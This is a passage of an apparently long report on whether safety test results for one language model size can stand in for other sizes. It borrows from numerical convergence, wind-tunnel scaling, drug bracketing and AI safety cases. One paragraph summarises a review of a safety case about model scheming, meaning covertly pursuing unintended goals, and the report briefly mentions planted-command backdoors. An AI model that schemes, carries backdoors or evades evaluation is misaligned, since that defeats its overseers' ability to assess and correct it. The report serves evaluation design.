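| 0.80, 0.84, 0.94 | 2.5 | Monotonic divergence |
| 0.80, 0.84, 0.74 | −2.5 | Oscillatory divergence |

The three invented language models from the start of the report gave unsafe answers 4%, 9% and 3% of the time, from smallest to largest. Treating the largest model as the finest grid gives a ratio of (9 − 3)/(4 − 9) = −1.2, which is oscillatory divergence. An auditor who applied this rule would have no basis for predicting a fourth model's rate.

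### Estimating the remaining error

When the spacing $h$ is small enough, the result approximately follows

$$\phi = \phi_0 + \alpha h^p,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the answer at zero spacing, $\alpha$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of convergence. A higher order means that the error shrinks faster as the grid gets finer. If each grid has $r$ times the spacing of the next finer one, three results are enough to estimate both the order and the answer at zero spacing:

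$$p = \frac{\ln\big[(\phi_3-\phi_2)/(\phi_2-\phi_1)\big]}{\ln r}, \qquad \phi_0 \approx \phi_1 + \frac{\phi_1-\phi_2}{r^p-1}.$$

The second formula is Richardson extrapolation, which Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1910 in a paper that applied it to the stresses in a masonry dam.

Suppose the spacing halves each time and the results are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.94. The result changes by 0.10 and then by 0.04, so $r^p$ is 2.5 and the observed order $p$ is $\ln 2.5/\ln 2$, or about 1.32. The extrapolated result is 0.94 + 0.04/1.5, or about 0.967.

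Engineers often use the extrapolation to put an error band around the fine-grid result. Patrick Roache proposed a standard way to do this, the grid convergence index (GCI), in *Perspective*:

$$\mathrm{GCI} = F_s\,\frac{|\phi_1-\phi_2|/|\phi_1|}{r^p-1}.$$

With a safety factor $F_s$ of 1.25, the index in this example is about 3.5%. The engineer would report 0.94 plus or minus 0.033, a band that just includes the extrapolated answer.

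The denominator removes an easy way to make the result look stable. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a guide for aerospace engineers, notes that choosing two nearly identical grids can make the raw difference between their results small. Similarly, a small difference in results between models of 7 and 8 billion parameters is little evidence that the curve has levelled off.

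With only two grids, an engineer cannot measure the order and has to assume one. Given only the results 0.90 and 0.94, an engineer who assumed an order of 2 would estimate the remaining error at 0.013, half of the three-grid estimate. With a safety factor of 1.25, the error band would end at 0.957, below the extrapolated answer. The NPARC Alliance recommends a factor of 3 for two grids, which extends the band to 0.98.

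Phillips and Roy (2014) note that all of this works only in the asymptotic range, where the grids are fine enough for the power law to hold. NPARC Alliance checks this by comparing the index for the two finer grids with the index for the two coarser ones. In its example, the airflow through a supersonic inlet, the comparison gives 1.002, where 1 is ideal. But if the engineer calculates the order from the same three grids, this check reduces to $\phi_1/\phi_2$, which is close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close, whether or not the power law holds. The observed order of 1.79 is better evidence in that example, because it is near the theoretical value of 2. A fourth grid would be a stronger test. In the invented example it should give about 0.956, and a result of 0.93 would be strong evidence against the extrapolation.

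Knowing the theoretical order also helps engineers recognize results that look too good to trust. If the three results had been 0.80, 0.93 and 0.94, the observed order would be 3.7 and the index only 0.1%. Eça and Hoekstra distrust an observed order above the theoretical one and widen the margin to at least 1.25 times the largest difference between results, which is about 19% here for a second-order method.

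Using more grids does not always give a reliable estimate of how fast the error shrinks. Eça and Hoekstra tested two versions of a flow program on problems constructed to have known answers, with 20 grids in each set. The error in the main velocity usually shrank with an order of 2.0, as theory predicts. On evenly spaced grids, however, one problem gave an order of 0.5 in one version and 4.3 in the other, although each estimate used 11 grids. A closely related problem on the same grids behaved normally. Eça and Hoekstra traced the difference to the viscosity assumed near the wall, so a grid that is fine enough for one problem may be too coarse for a similar one.

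### When the results oscillate

Engineers disagree about what to report when the results change direction. The journal's procedure includes a simulated flow over a step, in which the air speed at one point was 6.0909 on the coarse grid, 5.9624 on the medium grid and 6.0042 on the fine grid. There are at least three ways to treat these numbers:

| Treatment | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Journal of Fluids Engineering: ignore the change of sign and calculate the index | 0.5% |
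| Eça and Hoekstra: three times the largest difference between results | 6.4% |
| TMR: give no index | N/A |

The last rule is from *Summary of Uncertainty Procedure* (2018), which describes the practice of TMR, a website on turbulence modelling. Eça and Hoekstra call their factor of 3 an "acceptable guess" that needs more corroboration. The 0.5% would be the hardest figure to defend in a safety audit, because its formula describes a steady approach to a limit, which these results do not show.

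Oscillation is also common. It appeared at 20% of the 22 points examined in the same simulation, and at 80% in a simulation of smoother flow. A single run can therefore settle in one place but not in another. An auditor should likewise expect that some behaviours in a model family may settle while others don't, and check each one separately.

If engineers can run more than three grids, they fit a curve to all the results. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) supplied at least nine levels of grid refinement for each test case in a workshop on these methods. Eça and Hoekstra (2014), in *A procedure for the estimation of the numerical uncertainty of CFD calculations*, fit four kinds of formula and choose between them by how much the results scatter around each.

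### Scale models and the drag crisis

In a wind tunnel, the difference in scale is physical. NASA's *Drag of a Sphere* gives the drag force on an object as

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_d\,\rho V^2 A,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ is its speed and $A$ is a reference area. The drag coefficient $C_d$ accounts for everything else, including shape. Engineers measure it on a small model and apply it to a full-sized object of the same shape. This works only if the air flows around both in the same way, so they match dimensionless numbers instead of size. One is the Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound. Another is the Reynolds number,

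$$Re = \frac{\rho V l}{\eta},$$

where $l$ is the object's length and $\eta$ is the viscosity of the air.

A one-tenth scale model needs ten times the speed to keep the same Reynolds number. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the model must be tested at 300 metres per second, which is close to the speed of sound, so the Mach number no longer matches. Engineers can instead keep the original speed and raise the air pressure tenfold, which makes the air ten times as dense.

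For most shapes, the drag coefficient stays nearly constant over a wide range of Reynolds numbers. But for a smooth sphere, it falls sharply near a Reynolds number of 300,000, from about 0.5 to about 0.2, in what engineers call the drag crisis. An engineer who tested a sphere at 200,000 and applied the coefficient at 400,000 would predict 2.5 times the real drag. One who tested at 400,000 and applied the coefficient at 200,000 would predict 60% too little. The drag force can also fall as speed rises. If the speed rises by 40% and the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2, drag falls by about a fifth.

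In 1912, researchers at Göttingen found that their drag coefficients for spheres were twice those Gustave Eiffel had measured in Paris. They supposed he had left out a factor of 2 (Eckert, 2017, *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*). Eiffel repeated his tests and found that both sets of results were right. His sphere, 16.2 centimetres across, had a high coefficient below about 12 metres per second and a low one above it. The Göttingen tunnel reached only 10 metres per second, according to the French magazine *Reflets de la physique* (2020), so the researchers there had seen only the high coefficient. After they raised the tunnel's speed, they saw the drop too.

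Ludwig Prandtl, who led the Göttingen group, explained that above the critical speed, the thin layer of air next to the sphere becomes turbulent and follows the surface further round. It separates at about 130 degrees from the front instead of about 90, which narrows the wake and reduces drag. Prandtl confirmed this in 1914 by putting a thin wire around a sphere to make the layer turbulent early. Werlé, in *Flow Past a Sphere Near the Critical Reynolds Number*, repeated the experiment in water and produced the low-drag flow at a Reynolds number of only 30,000.

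Matching the Reynolds number is not enough if the surfaces differ. NASA's *Drag on a Baseball* estimates that at a Reynolds number of 220,000, the drag coefficient is about 0.5 for a smooth ball but about 0.3 for a baseball, which has raised stitches. Eiffel's figures imply a drop in the coefficient at a Reynolds number of roughly 130,000, less than half the modern value, probably because the air in his tunnel was less smooth or his sphere was rougher.

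The drag coefficient can rise again at higher Reynolds numbers. *Experiments on the flow past a circular cylinder at very high Reynolds number* (Roshko, 1961) used a pressurized tunnel to reach Reynolds numbers of up to 10 million. The cylinder's drag coefficient rose from its low value to 0.7 at 3.5 million and then stayed level. An engineer who had found the first drop and stopped at 1 million would have missed the rise. Measuring across the whole range of interest avoids this error. *Experiments on the flow past spheres at very high Reynolds numbers* (Achenbach, 1972) reports such measurements for smooth spheres between 50,000 and 6 million.

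### Matching ratios in learned systems

In linear regression, the ratio of features to training examples plays a role close to that of a Reynolds number. The excess risk in Hastie and colleagues' first formula depends on this ratio, the signal and the noise, but not separately on the number of features. With a noise variance of 1, a planned model with 900 features and 1,000 examples has an expected excess risk of about 9. A prototype with 90 features and 100 examples has the same ratio and roughly the same risk, but one with 90 features and all 1,000 examples has a risk of only 0.1, which would mislead the developer.

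An auditor could apply the same idea to safety training. If a developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 40,000 conversations, a 1-billion-parameter prototype trained on all of them has eight times as much data per parameter. The prototype should use 5,000 conversations to match the ratio. It should also match the larger model in the number of passes through the data, the share of wrong labels and the strength of regularization, because each can move or flatten a double descent peak, much as stitches change the drag on a ball.

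But 5,000 conversations may cover fewer kinds of harmful request, so the prototype might refuse less often for a reason unrelated to the ratio. The model car at 300 metres per second has the same problem, because matching one number prevents matching another. Aerodynamicists know which numbers matter because they have the equations of motion. For neural networks, the nearest equivalent is Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity, which an outside auditor cannot measure. Matching data to parameters also addresses only double descent, and gives no protection against a larger model that has learned to follow a planted command.

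### Margins without a theorem

Auditors can still adopt the engineers' methods. They need at least three sizes, because with two they cannot tell whether the changes are getting smaller. Before testing, they should define convergence, for example by requiring that each change be in the same direction as the last and at most half as large, and that the final change be below 1 percentage point. With only two sizes, or with results that oscillate, they should use a much larger margin or decline to give a figure.

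Auditors cannot reuse the grid convergence index's safety factors of 1.25 and 3. Engineers have evaluated the index on several hundred fluid simulations, which don't show that either factor is right for refusals. To find a suitable factor, researchers could take many model families, withhold the result for the largest model in each, and count how often a proposed margin covers it. Wu and Wei's check of their own predictions is a start, but it covers only safety probes.

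Noise is a bigger problem for auditors than for engineers. Suppose three models, each four times the size of the one before, have measured unsafe-answer rates of 8%, 6% and 5%. The convergence ratio is 0.5 and the extrapolated rate is 4%, so the largest model's remaining error is about 1 point. But with 1,000 prompts per model, the drop from 6% to 5% has a standard error of 1 point, as large as the drop itself. The journal's procedure recommends keeping the error from unfinished calculation at least ten times smaller than the discretization error. Holding sampling noise to the same standard would require about 100,000 independent prompts per model. If the rate also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer would need about 800 runs at each size.

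The most fundamental difference is that every grid estimates the same exact solution, whereas each model in a family has its own true rate of unsafe answers. A coarse grid's result stops mattering once a finer one is available, but people may use all the models, so even a perfect estimate of the rate at infinite size would not clear the 8-billion-parameter model. Numerical theory also shows that, for a suitable method and problem, a limit exists and the error should shrink at a known rate. Many scaling formulas have the same algebraic form as Richardson's, with one over the model size in place of the grid spacing, but their exponents come from fitting the data. No comparable theorem covers how often a language model gives unsafe answers, so an auditor who finds an exponent of 3.7 has no theoretical value to compare it with.

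Some researchers have used Richardson extrapolation in machine learning. Bach (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning*, combined estimates from different values of a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training. In the cases he studied, extrapolation never reduced performance much and sometimes improved it greatly. *Extrapolating from Regularised Solutions for Solving Ill-Conditioned Linear Systems in Machine Learning* (2026) applies the method to systems of linear equations that are hard to solve accurately. It solves the system with a stabilizing term at several strengths $\sigma$, fits a polynomial $f_n$ through the results, and evaluates it at $\sigma = 0$. Both papers vary a setting within one problem, where the target stays the same, rather than the size of the model.

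The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the error:

$$|f(0)-f_n(0)| \le (1+\lambda)\,\inf_{p}\,\sup_{0\le\sigma\le\sigma_{\max}}|f(\sigma)-p(\sigma)|.$$

Here $f$ is the true curve, $\lambda$ depends on the strengths tested and the kind of polynomial, and the last factor is the largest gap between the true curve and the best-fitting polynomial. For a straight line through two strengths, one twice the other, $1+\lambda$ is 4. For a parabola through three evenly spaced strengths, with the gap between them equal to the smallest, it is 8. A more flexible polynomial therefore has to fit the true curve more closely to give the same guarantee, twice as closely in this example. The bound also depends on the fit over the whole interval down to zero, including the part without any results. Mathematicians can work out how smooth the curve is there for linear equations, but an auditor studying a model's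 refusals would have to know the shape of the curve at sizes nobody has tested.

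## What a safety case would need before relying on another size

Engineers often have to approve a product without testing every version of it. In aviation, nuclear power and other regulated industries, they justify this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A developer that releases one model because one of a different size passed its tests is already making such an argument, even if nobody writes it down. Writing it down shows which steps are supported by evidence and which rest only on assumptions about size.

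### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a language model is too weak to help cyberattackers much. The template has four main components. A claim is a statement about the world, such as that the model cannot help an amateur find security holes in critical infrastructure. Evidence can be test results, expert opinion, development logs or independent reviews. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims add up to a larger one. A defeater is a specific reason why the claim might be false or the evidence insufficient.

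The template relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each type of attacker and target, and needs a further claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check. Goemans and colleagues replace "the model is bad at finding security holes" with "the model failed a set of security puzzles", and add a side-claim that the puzzles represent the real work.

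Clearing a small model because a large one passed is also a substitution, and it needs its own side-claim that the two models are alike in whatever determines the risk. A defeater for that side-claim should be specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "the developer trained the small model on half as many refusal examples" rather than "the small model might be different."

### How other industries treat untested cases

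In nuclear engineering, a cliff-edge effect is an abrupt worsening caused by a small change in conditions. For example, if floodwater is just below a plant's emergency generators, a slight rise could disable them all. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency revised SSR-2/1, its standard for nuclear power plant design (IAEA, 2016). The revised standard stresses margins wide enough to avoid cliff edges, according to course slides from Tokai University (2025). Equipment that forms the last barrier against a large or early release of radioactive material must also have margins for hazards more severe than the ones its designers selected. The agency strengthened its general rules on safety assessment in the same way, according to a second set of Tokai University (2025) slides.

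A margin of this kind applies to the cause, such as the height of a flood. AI developers more often keep a margin on the outcome, as Google does with its alert thresholds. An outcome margin may not protect against a cliff edge. In the first regression example, a model with half as many features as training examples has an excess risk of 1, well below a limit of 3. But a model 1.5 times that size reaches the limit, and one 1.8 times that size has an excess risk of 9.

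An auditor could test models somewhat smaller and larger than the planned one, and approve only the range of sizes over which every result stayed well below the limit. A model released exactly as tested would not need these extra tests, because its size will not change. The stricter rule for last barriers would suit models that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists another lesson of Fukushima, that a plant's layers of protection should be independent of one another. Auditors need the same independence in their evidence, because if one automated judge scores every test of every model, its mistakes could make the whole model family look safe.

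Drug makers can use a method that resembles testing only the smallest and largest models in a family. They must test stored samples repeatedly to show how well a product keeps. Q1D, an international guideline published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) among others, lets them reduce this work through "bracketing". A manufacturer tests only the extremes of a factor such as strength or container size at every time point, and assumes that they represent everything in between. For tablets of 2, 4 and 6 milligrams, it may be able to leave out the 4-milligram one, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology (2005).

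A peak in the middle violates this assumption. In the invented family with unsafe-answer rates of 4%, 9% and 3%, only the middle model failed. The drug maker also has a better reason to expect no peak. If all three tablets come from the same powder, they differ mainly in quantity, and a chemist can often predict how quantity affects decay.

The guideline allows bracketing only if the manufacturer can show that the strengths it chose are the extremes. Parameter counts show which language models are the smallest and largest, but an auditor needs to know which are at the extremes of risk. In the invented family, those are the middle model and the largest.

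Makers of medical devices often test the version most likely to fail and use the result for the rest of the product family. They have to justify their choice of worst case, and sometimes basic mechanics is enough. For a solid round rod of diameter $d$ under a bending moment $M$, the greatest stress is

$$\sigma = \frac{32M}{\pi d^3}.$$

The same load puts about 3.4 times as much stress on a 4-millimetre rod as on a 6-millimetre rod. If the thin rod survives, an engineer can expect a thicker one of the same metal to survive too. But if the danger is metal dissolving into the patient's body, the thick rod may be the worst case, because it has 1.5 times the surface area for the same length.

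Which model in a family is the worst case also depends on the danger being tested. The largest is usually the most likely to have dangerous skills, and the smallest is usually the most likely to comply with plain harmful requests, so an auditor testing worst cases would need at least two models. Only past trends would support that choice, since no formula like the one for the rod rules out a mid-sized model being worse.

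### What AI safety cases and their critics say about proxies

Published work on AI safety cases has focused on whether test tasks can stand in for real harm, rather than whether one model size can stand in for another. Goemans and colleagues consider their security puzzles adequate if a model that fails them would pose no concern in the real scenario. They suggest setting the pass mark by measuring how well an amateur and an apprentice do with only an internet search. One defeater they list is that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks the model does badly on.

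*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that failing a test task rules out the danger only if success on that task is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The same reasoning applies to model size. If the large model can do every dangerous task that the small one can, then the large model's failure at a dangerous task rules out success by the small one. A single dangerous task that the small model can do and the large one cannot would invalidate this inference.

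Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with review by outside experts. They say development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. Since they also think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, the full proposal could halt much work, and developers would probably resist it. It is easier to accept their narrower point that nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests without justifying the assumptions involved.

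In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases from the viewpoint of older safety-critical industries. They point out that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to its claim about new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. They also object to the focus on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and passing a test is only one part of the case for it. A case built this way would record how training differed between models in a family, which an auditor comparing sizes needs to know.

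The most detailed criticism, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The review found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. The model failed all eleven tests of whether it understood its own situation, but these failures were much weaker evidence than they seemed because nine of the tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it needed to change a configuration file.

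Barrett and colleagues also argue that results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next unless the developer controls and retests its changes. Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover "immediate successors" for four months, but the reviewers found this limit was not tied to anything measurable. If an update can invalidate a result, so can a change of size, since that usually involves a separate training run.

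None of these four works treats a change of model size as a step that needs its own argument. Goemans and colleagues come closest, remarking that tracking how performance changes with size across a family could give some evidence against sudden jumps in ability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a small increase in scale could give a model many dangerous abilities at once, but they are concerned with future models, not smaller ones released alongside a tested model. Barrett and colleagues mention only in passing that a model's awareness of its situation appears to grow with size, and Feakins and colleagues do not discuss size.

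Some critics doubt that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and cite Ryan Greenblatt's argument that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Barrett and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: having outside reviewers try to prove that the system is unsafe. Another is for the developer to decide, before testing starts, which results would make it abandon the argument.

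### A worked argument for three models

The following argument is an original illustration with invented numbers, and no published safety case makes it. A developer wants to release chat assistants with 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters on its own service. Auditors have fully tested only the largest. It could not give useful help with a serious cyberattack, even when experts pushed it, and it gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, which is below the 5% limit.

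The main claim is that the two smaller models are safe enough to release on this service with respect to cyberattacks and harmful requests. It depends on one claim about capability and another about propensity.

- **Capability:** Neither smaller model can give useful help with a serious cyberattack. The evidence is the large model's failure in the full test, together with a short set of attack tasks on which both smaller models did worse than the large one. The argument is that the large model could also help with any attack that a smaller one could help with.
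- **Propensity:** Each smaller model gives unsafe answers to no more than 5% of harmful requests. The evidence is each model's own result on the same 2,000 requests, which was 3% for the 8-billion model and 4% for the 2-billion model. The large model's 2% is not evidence for this claim.

The table gives four defeaters, with a check for each and the result that would force a full test of the smaller model.

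| Defeater | Check | Result that forces a full test |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller model had a different training recipe | Compare the training records of all three models, stage by stage | A difference that could raise a risk the short tests do not measure, or a missing record |
| Risk peaks between the tested sizes | Give every model to be released the same short tests | A smaller model repeatedly succeeds at an attack task that the large one cannot do, or the middle model's unsafe-answer rate is over 2 points above both of the others |
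| The benchmarks miss a dangerous behaviour | List the ways each model could cause harm, and have specialists test each model freely | A serious failure that the large model did not show, or a route to harm that no test covers |
| The sample is too small | Calculate the highest unsafe-answer rate consistent with the results | That rate is still above 5% after 10,000 requests |

Commercial models of different sizes almost always differ in their training, so the rule would save no testing if every difference required a full test. The auditors have to ask which risks each difference could affect. If the developer gave the 8-billion model extra training on computer code, the large model's failure on cyberattack tests no longer shows that the smaller model is harmless, and experts should test the smaller model's cyberattack skills in full. If the only difference is the number of refusal examples,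 the short propensity test already measures most of the effect. If the developer distilled the 2-billion model from another company's model and knows little about that model's training, the auditors should test everything.

A peak at 15 billion parameters would not affect the propensity claim, because the auditors measured all three models the developer is releasing and none is that size. Variation between training runs doesn't matter either, because the auditors are judging these particular models, not the effect of size in general.

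The capability claim is more vulnerable because it depends on the large model being the most dangerous. Total scores could hide a counterexample. Suppose the large model solves 6 of 40 attack tasks and the 8-billion-parameter model solves 4, including one that the large model failed. The smaller model would still satisfy the European Code's benchmark condition on this test. The auditors should therefore compare the models task by task and give both, say, ten fresh attempts at any task where the smaller one did better. If the smaller model succeeds in most of its attempts and the large one in none, the argument has failed for that kind of attack.

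If the rate of unsafe answers reverses direction as model size increases, that matters even when every model is below the limit. If the rates were 2%, 4.5% and 1% from smallest to largest, all three models would pass, but the middle model's result would suggest that something other than size had affected its behaviour. The auditors would not know what else had changed, so a full test would look for other effects.

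The defeater about missing behaviours is the hardest to answer, because no set of tests can show that nothing has been left out. A lack of skill can also be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues warn that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm, citing a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. A small model that confidently recommends the wrong dose of a drug may be more dangerous than a large one that knows the right dose. The large model's results set an upper limit only on harms that require skill, so the auditors should measure other harms directly on each model. Some doubt remains even if open-ended testing by specialists finds nothing serious. Barrett and colleagues argue that a developer should estimate this remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

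If a sample is too small to clear a model, auditors should test more requests before turning to a full test. They could not have cleared the 2-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 requests, but with 2,000, the highest true rate consistent with its measured 4% is 4.9%. Even with 10,000 requests, they could not clear a model with a measured rate above about 4.6%. A full test would then have to establish how harmful the unsafe answers are and whether real users are likely to get them.

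Rare failures are a more serious problem. If a model gives no unsafe answers to $n$ independent requests, its true rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 2,000 requests is therefore consistent with 1,500 unsafe answers per million. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, which would take about three billion tests without a failure. For the gravest dangers, no practical number of requests can show that a model of any size will refuse reliably enough. The case has to show that the model lacks the skill, or that safeguards outside the model would stop the harm.

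The argument covers only the versions of these three models that the auditors tested. If the developer retrains one, the auditors should repeat the short tests and compare the training records again. A later 15-billion-parameter model would need its own tests, even though its size lies between those of two approved models.

### Whether testing every size costs too much

The obvious objection to outside review is that it adds to the weeks of expert work a full test already takes. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of comments on one safety case, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months. They acknowledge that developers under commercial pressure will want something quicker.

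In the worked argument, auditors compromise by fully testing the large model, giving all three models a short screen, and fully testing a smaller model only if the screen flags it. Suppose that each screen takes a tenth of the effort of a full test and flags 20% of smaller models, including false alarms. Suppose also that 10% of smaller models have a serious problem, that the screen misses 30% of those problems, and that a full test misses none. These figures are invented to show what the decision depends on.

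| Approach | Cost per family, in full tests | Problem models released per 100 families |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of the large model only | 1.0 | 20 |
| Full test of the large model, a screen for all three, and full tests where flagged | 1.7 | 6 |
| Full tests of all three models | 3.0 | 0 |

Adding the screen takes the equivalent of 70 full tests per 100 families and stops 14 problem models, or 5 full tests for each one stopped. Moving from the screen to full tests of everything takes another 130 and stops the remaining 6, at about 22 full tests each. The screen therefore stops many more problem models for the same amount of testing, but whether the extra full tests are worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining models could do. Twenty-two full tests would be very little to stop a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a lot to keep one slightly flattering assistant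 off the market.

British safety law has a principle for such choices, and Feakins and colleagues recommend it for AI. Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop reducing it only when the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" meant three times the benefit, the developer in this example could skip the extra full tests only if releasing a problem model would cause damage worth less than about seven full tests. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would let it skip them for damage worth up to 22 full tests.

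The extra full tests may also cost less than the objection assumes. Experts can reuse much of the work they did for the large model, such as building attack tasks and training human participants, when they test smaller models in the same family. If each later full test cost half as much as the first, the cost of stopping one of the remaining problem models would fall from the equivalent of 22 full tests to about 8.

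The case for relying on the screen is strongest when serious problems in smaller models are rare, as is most likely with dangerous skills. If only 1% of these models had such a problem, with the same number of false alarms, the number of full tests needed would rise to about 240. Problems with refusals are probably more common in smaller models, but the screen measures those directly.

The 30% miss rate is the least certain of these figures. A developer that fully tests only the models its screen flags will never learn how many problems the screen misses. It could find out by also fully testing a few smaller models that passed, chosen at random from several families. If those tests keep finding serious problems, the screen is too weak to justify skipping full tests.
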